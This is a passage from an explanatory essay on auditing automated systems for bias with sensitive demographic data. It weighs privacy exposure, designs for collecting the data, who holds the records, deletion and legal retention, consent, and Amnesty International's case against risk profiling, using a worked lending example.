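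An accurate total can also expose individuals. If an audit shows that 95% of the people on a housing estate belong to group B, a neighbour can usually guess correctly the group of someone who refused to take part. Under differential privacy, this isn't a breach, because the figure would have been almost the same with or without that person's record. Partnership on AI quotes a well-known description of the method as "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population". The first half of that description is too strong when a fact about the population lets someone make a good guess about an individual.

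Adding enough noise to hide where a community lives would make the audit useless, so the auditor has to decide which breakdowns to publish. To explain the impact ratio of 0.67 in the hiring example from the first section, the auditor needed to know how many members of each group lived in the north and south. The employer could publish the ratio and attribute it to the tool's preference for northern applicants, without publishing how many members of B live in each district.

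## Deciding whether to go ahead and what to keep afterwards

Every audit that uses real people's data exposes somebody, so an organisation should decide whether an audit is worth the risk before it asks about or guesses anyone's demographic group. It should establish what harm the audit could reveal, whether anyone will act on the result, which attribute the audit needs, and who might misuse the records. It helps to answer these questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. The organisation can then choose the design that exposes people least while still detecting a disparity large enough to matter.

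The example lender from the section on proxy errors has 7,700 white applicants and 2,300 Black applicants. It denies loans to 10% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants, but it doesn't yet know these rates.

### What to settle before choosing a design

The harm here would be that the lender's software turns down Black applicants who would have repaid their loans. A gap in denial rates can't prove this, but it would give the lender a reason to examine the software's rules. Before seeing any results, the lender should write down the smallest gap that would make it act, say five percentage points. Otherwise it can decide afterwards that the gap it found was too small to matter.

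Some harms can be found without knowing which demographic group anyone belongs to. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the American civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives an example from Instagram. A review found that the site had mistaken posts about the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem for references to a similarly named organisation on its list of dangerous groups. The mistake probably restricted Palestinian users' freedom of expression, and Meta could correct it without a list of Palestinian users. The lender could likewise check a sample of denied applications for obvious mistakes before it measures anything by race.

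Someone with authority over the software then has to agree to act on a bad result. *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (McCullough and Villeneuve, 2025), written for the Partnership on AI, tells organisations to plan how they will secure this commitment before they collect data. It recommends withdrawing a system if nobody can correct its bias. For example, the head of lending might agree in writing to change or suspend the software if the gap exceeds five points and the lender can't justify it.

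Without such a commitment, the audit would expose applicants' data and probably do nothing for them. But a reluctant company could use this test as an excuse, by refusing to commit and then saying that measuring would be pointless. A refusal is a good reason for a regulator to step in, or for outsiders to test the software with invented applicants. McCullough and Villeneuve also point out that a system may go on discriminating while its owner studies it. The lender could have staff recheck denials until the audit is finished.

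The lender suspects a disparity by race, so it should not add questions about religion or sexual orientation just because it is already sending out a form. If it later suspects another kind of bias, it can decide then whether to collect data on it.

Who might misuse the records depends on the attribute and the place. For this lender, the most likely misusers are a thief, a marketing department that wants to sort customers by race, and an agency with legal powers. Data on sexual orientation would be far more dangerous in a country where gay sex is a crime. New uses can also appear quickly. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a tool that the US government developed in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. By March 2020, officials had told federal prisons to use it to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

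### One lender, three designs

The lender could add a permanent race field to its files and ask every applicant to fill it in. It could instead arrange a single voluntary survey in which applicants give their answers to an outside body. Or it could estimate race probabilities from names and addresses, use them in an encrypted calculation that returns only totals, and then delete the probabilities.

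In the survey, the lender sends each applicant a link containing a random code. The outside body receives the answers and the lending decisions labelled with those codes, and only the lender can match a code to a name. Suppose 10% of applicants respond. Suppose also that the temporary estimates have the same errors as in the earlier example, where the proxy data understated how many of the denied applicants were Black.

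| | Permanent race column | One-time survey by an outside body | Temporary estimates with encrypted totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief could get | Applicants' names, stated race and loan decisions | About 1,000 coded answers, and names only by also breaking into the lender | After the audit, no race records, but names and addresses from which to guess race |
| Which insiders could identify people | Lender's staff with access to the column | Staff of the two organisations, if they cooperate | Lender's staff who can rerun the estimates |
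| What a court could order | The whole column, for as long as it exists | The answers and the key to the codes, until either organisation deletes its part | A new set of estimates |
| Measured gap, when the true gap is 10 points | 10 points, give or take 1.8 | 10 points, give or take 5.6, if the people who answer are typical | 4.8 points, with a range of 1.3 to 8.3 |
| What else it can measure | Trends, smaller groups and individual complaints | Any attribute people are willing to state, but only once | Trends, but only for attributes that names and addresses suggest |

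The temporary estimates expose people least. They put the gap at 4.8 points, just under the lender's limit of five, but the range around that figure excludes zero and extends well above five, so the lender can't rule out a gap that matters. The lender would then have a specific reason to run the survey, which would probably show a gap above five points. A permanent column would be hard to justify at that stage, because the lender would already know enough to act.

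If the lender had set its limit at three points, the survey would often miss a gap of that size, and the lender would need more answers, either from a larger survey or from a permanent column. The choice of design therefore depends on how large a gap the lender considers unacceptable. A lender that chose a high limit to avoid collecting data would be accepting more discrimination in exchange for more privacy.

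American law would narrow these options. For most loans other than mortgages, Regulation B prohibits the race column and would allow the survey only as a self-test, so a US car lender might have to rely on the estimates, which are the weakest of the three measurements.

Starting with estimates also conflicts with McCullough and Villeneuve's guidelines, which put people's right to describe themselves first and treat inference as a last resort. Their objection is reasonable, because the estimates would include all 10,000 applicants without asking them, while the survey includes only people who agree. Bogen is more open to inference that produces only totals, provided the organisation works closely with the communities concerned. The lender could reduce the conflict by announcing the audit and letting applicants opt out, as Airbnb did when it measured perceived race. Meta offered people a choice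 about its race survey, but Bogen found no such option for its estimates from names and addresses.

### Who holds the records and who can open them

Meta's survey of Instagram users shows how an outside organization can collect answers without learning who gave them. According to Bogen, Meta replaced users' account numbers with random ones before a survey company asked about their race, and stored the table linking the two sets of numbers separately from the answers. The answers then went to several institutions in encrypted pieces, so none of them had a readable copy, but Meta could still calculate totals. Bogen's account relies on what companies have published about their own systems, so it describes how they intended the safeguards to work, not how well they worked.

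People may also be more willing to give demographic data to an outside body. In a British government survey that Bogen cites, 65% of respondents said they would be comfortable giving it to a third party for fairness tests. They trusted consumer rights organisations most in this role and technology companies least. A 2024 IAPP article suggests that independent bodies could hold the data and set common standards for bias tests.

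The contract with the outside body matters as much as the encryption. It should forbid other uses of the answers and require the body to delete them by a set date. It should also deny the lender any right to see individual answers, because American courts can order a company to produce documents that it has a legal right to obtain, even if another organisation holds them. An agency that wants the answers would then have to approach the outside body directly, though it could still get an order against that body.

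Inside either organisation, few people need to see individual rows. Meta lets analysts use its race estimation tool only after a committee from its civil rights, legal, policy and technical teams approves the request. The tool returns only totals, and only for groups above a minimum size. Bogen found no organisation that publicly described using software to block the use of demographic data for anything other than fairness testing, so analysts with access may be able to run analyses that the rules forbid.

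An access log, which records who opened which data and when, can help catch such an analyst. The log should be kept on a system that the analysts and their managers can't edit. It should identify the people in the data by code and leave out their race, or it becomes a second sensitive file. Someone also has to read the log, and even then it can't show what an authorised person did with a photograph of the screen.

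Under strict separation, only a compliance team can test for bias, and it tends to find problems late, when the developers have little time to look for a less discriminatory model. Bogen suggests that letting developers run tests themselves, with stronger controls to prevent misuse, could lead to better models. But developers could use exact results to work out people's race, so the lender would have to add noise to the results and limit the number of tests.

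### What deletion protects and what it destroys

Deleting records prevents anyone from stealing or subpoenaing them later. Bogen reports that Airbnb and Meta each set a 30-day limit on keeping individual demographic data, and that the Partnership on AI recommends 90 days. McCullough and Villeneuve set no number of days, but want organisations to destroy every copy as soon as they finish using the data for the purpose people agreed to.

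Deleting the data also destroys evidence. If the lender deletes the survey answers after 30 days, another analyst can't recheck the result. A Black applicant who sues the following year can't use the answers to show how the software treated others. If someone accuses the lender of leaving denied applicants out of the file, the lender can't produce the file to prove otherwise. The lender may also have to ask people for the information again at the next audit.

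An organisation cannot always choose when to delete data. In the United States, a company can usually follow a routine deletion schedule until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but must then preserve all relevant evidence, including records due for deletion. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a court can tell the jury to assume that they would have hurt the company's case. Before people answer, the lender should therefore tell them that a legal dispute could delay deletion.

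Even without a dispute, EEOC rules require private employers to keep job applications and other personnel records they have made for at least a year. If someone files a charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. A hiring audit table that links applicants' race to their results could fall under both rules.

Regulation B similarly requires lenders to keep most consumer credit applications for 25 months, and records of a self-test for the same period. If the lender in the example relied on the self-test exception to ask about race, it could not promise to delete the answers after 30 days, and an agency would have more than two years to demand them. In the EU, by contrast, Article 4a requires the organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is earlier.

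### Keeping proof without keeping people's answers

An independent analyst can rerun the audit before the organisation deletes anything. The analyst should also compare the file with the lender's records to make sure it includes every applicant. These checks give much stronger evidence of honesty than a statement written after the data are deleted.

The lender can then keep the program that calculated the result, the version of the lending software it tested, the totals and the reasons for leaving anyone out. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend archiving code and documenting each decision so others can check the process. The lender should also keep the access log and a signed record of the deletion. An outsider could use these records to find a mistake in the method, but not a false entry in the deleted answers.

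A cryptographic fingerprint of the file shows whether a copy matches the original, so it helps only if a copy survives. The outside body could keep one encrypted copy and split the key with another organisation, so that neither could open it alone. This would make it much harder for a thief or dishonest employee to open the copy, although a court could order both organisations to cooperate.

Whether a sealed copy is worth that risk depends on the attribute. Race data from a lending audit may be important evidence for people who were refused loans, which is a good reason to keep a copy until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. In a country hostile to sexual minorities, the organisation should delete data on sexual orientation as soon as the law permits, even though this will make it harder to prove the audit was honest.

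The lender may not need individual demographic data to remedy the biased denials. Once it has corrected the software, it can reassess all 1,230 applicants it denied, whatever their race. This would cost more than contacting only the 460 Black applicants among them, but nobody would need a list of those 460 people. Bogen recognises that some remedies require individual records, and recommends protecting those records with extra technical and organisational barriers.

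A law that protects the records is stronger than a company's promise, but a later law can remove that protection. Congress removed it from US census records in 1942, two years after people had answered the census. American researchers who study health or behaviour can sometimes get a certificate of confidentiality, which generally bars them from disclosing participants' identifiable data in court without consent. A lender's own audit would probably not qualify, and Congress could change the rules for these certificates too. Anyone who relies on legal protection should still delete the data when they are no longer useful.

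### Collecting by default or only with a community's agreement

Some people think organisations should routinely collect demographic data and protect them well. US mortgage rules already work roughly this way. Supporters can point to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when most state and local records left out patients' race. Andrus and Villeneuve write that this largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. They also write that organisations commonly release a system, learn from individual complaints that it discriminates, and then hurriedly redesign it. Routinely collected data could reveal such problems earlier.

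Routine collection also creates a permanent column of demographic data, which is what a thief or a government agency would find most useful. Its safeguards are only as dependable as the organisation and government that control them. Bogen takes a middle position, arguing that organisations should look for bias even when they lack demographic data, but that the need to do so doesn't justify collecting it carelessly.

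McCullough and Villeneuve give more weight to consent. They start from "data justice", which they define as people's individual and collective right to choose whether, how and for what purpose they appear in a dataset. They say people should opt in for a limited time and be able to withdraw, and the organisation should tell them at the start if it can't undo some uses of their data. In its primer for product teams, Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, likewise recommends informed consent, a way to opt out, and regular checks that data collection still matches its intended use.

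Requiring consent creates the same non-response problem as any voluntary survey. McCullough and Villeneuve accept that samples may be smaller, and recommend working with community leaders to find out why people refuse. For groups too small to analyse without exposing anyone, they suggest interviews or focus groups. Interviews can reveal how a system harms people, but not how often.

Community involvement can mean very little. On McCullough and Villeneuve's scale, it ranges from filling in a questionnaire, probably without ever hearing the result, to running the assessment with advice from the organisation's team. The guidelines warn that companies can use participation to manufacture approval, yet their minimum standard for planning lets a team learn about affected communities from published research and intermediaries. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, a way for people to challenge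 whether the system should exist.

The lender could do better by giving an outside panel the power to reject the survey and publish the result. The panel should include several members from each affected group, since people in the same group often disagree. But the panel's approval should not replace individual consent.

### Systems that should end instead of being audited

Collecting data about people to make a system fairer assumes that the system should exist. The Partnership on AI has questioned this assumption for scores that help decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Most of the debate was about whether the scores were biased, although jailing someone based on statistical correlations itself departs seriously from legal norms. The organisation concluded that collecting demographic data in such cases would probably do more harm than good, because it would draw attention to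 problems that seem easier to solve.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly against risk profiling, or estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. Amnesty wants governments to ban it in law enforcement, migration and social security, even when it uses simple rules and a human makes the final decision.

Amnesty argues that profiling relies on data that reflect past discrimination, so it directs suspicion at the same groups again. Agencies also can't measure the risk of fraud reliably and may count honest mistakes as fraud. Extra checks on a group then uncover more violations in that group, which can lead the next version of the system to rate the group as riskier. Amnesty finds little evidence that profiling reduces crime or fraud. It concludes that governments can't justify the unequal treatment, so profiling in these areas violates human rights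 law.

Amnesty International thinks technical safeguards make matters worse by delaying bans. In its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), Amnesty researcher Alexander Laufer says, "There is no technical way to fix societal issues." Amnesty accepts that statistics can support a suspicion of discrimination, but not that they can prove its absence.

Algorithm Audit, which analysed the Dutch student grant checks, has taken a different approach. Its profiling standard uses random samples to test whether a criterion predicts misuse, and also checks whether it is closely tied to a protected trait. Algorithm Audit judged that distance from the parental home was an unsuitable criterion because it was strongly related to students' migration background. When Amnesty asked for comment, Algorithm Audit replied that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship"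 between each criterion and the risk. Amnesty objects that the standard doesn't explain what this means, and asks why a student's age should make them more inclined to misuse a grant.

The Dutch case partly supports Amnesty, because the government recognised the discrimination without waiting for a complete audit. But abolishing only the score would not have removed the larger disparity, which was in staff's choices. Amnesty wants agencies to investigate people based on concrete evidence about them or to select them at random, which would have dealt with both disparities.

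In the study of US tax audits, one simulated way of selecting returns found more money without auditing Black claimants more often than others, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that profiling always discriminates. The simulations covered only one tax credit, and they don't show that police or immigration authorities could achieve the same. Amnesty reviewed 133 academic publications and sought out some that were more favourable to profiling, but it also aimed to supply arguments against it. The review gives stronger evidence that many systems have failed than that no system could work.

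Random selection has a privacy advantage, because an inspector can confirm that a draw was random without knowing anyone's group. But if a profile works better than chance, random selection would find less misuse for the same number of checks. Amnesty doesn't accept a higher detection rate as a justification for checking marginalised groups more often. Anyone who does accept it would need an audit to find out how unequal the checks are.

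Amnesty doesn't extend its proposed ban to finance. It calls instead for independent human rights impact assessments of financial profiling that involve the affected communities, and wants organisations to suspend any system they can't show to be compatible with human rights. The lender's software could therefore stay in use if it passed such an assessment.

Even where a ban is justified, an audit of past decisions may help people whom the system has already harmed. It could show a court that one group faced far more checks than others, a use of statistics that Amnesty accepts.
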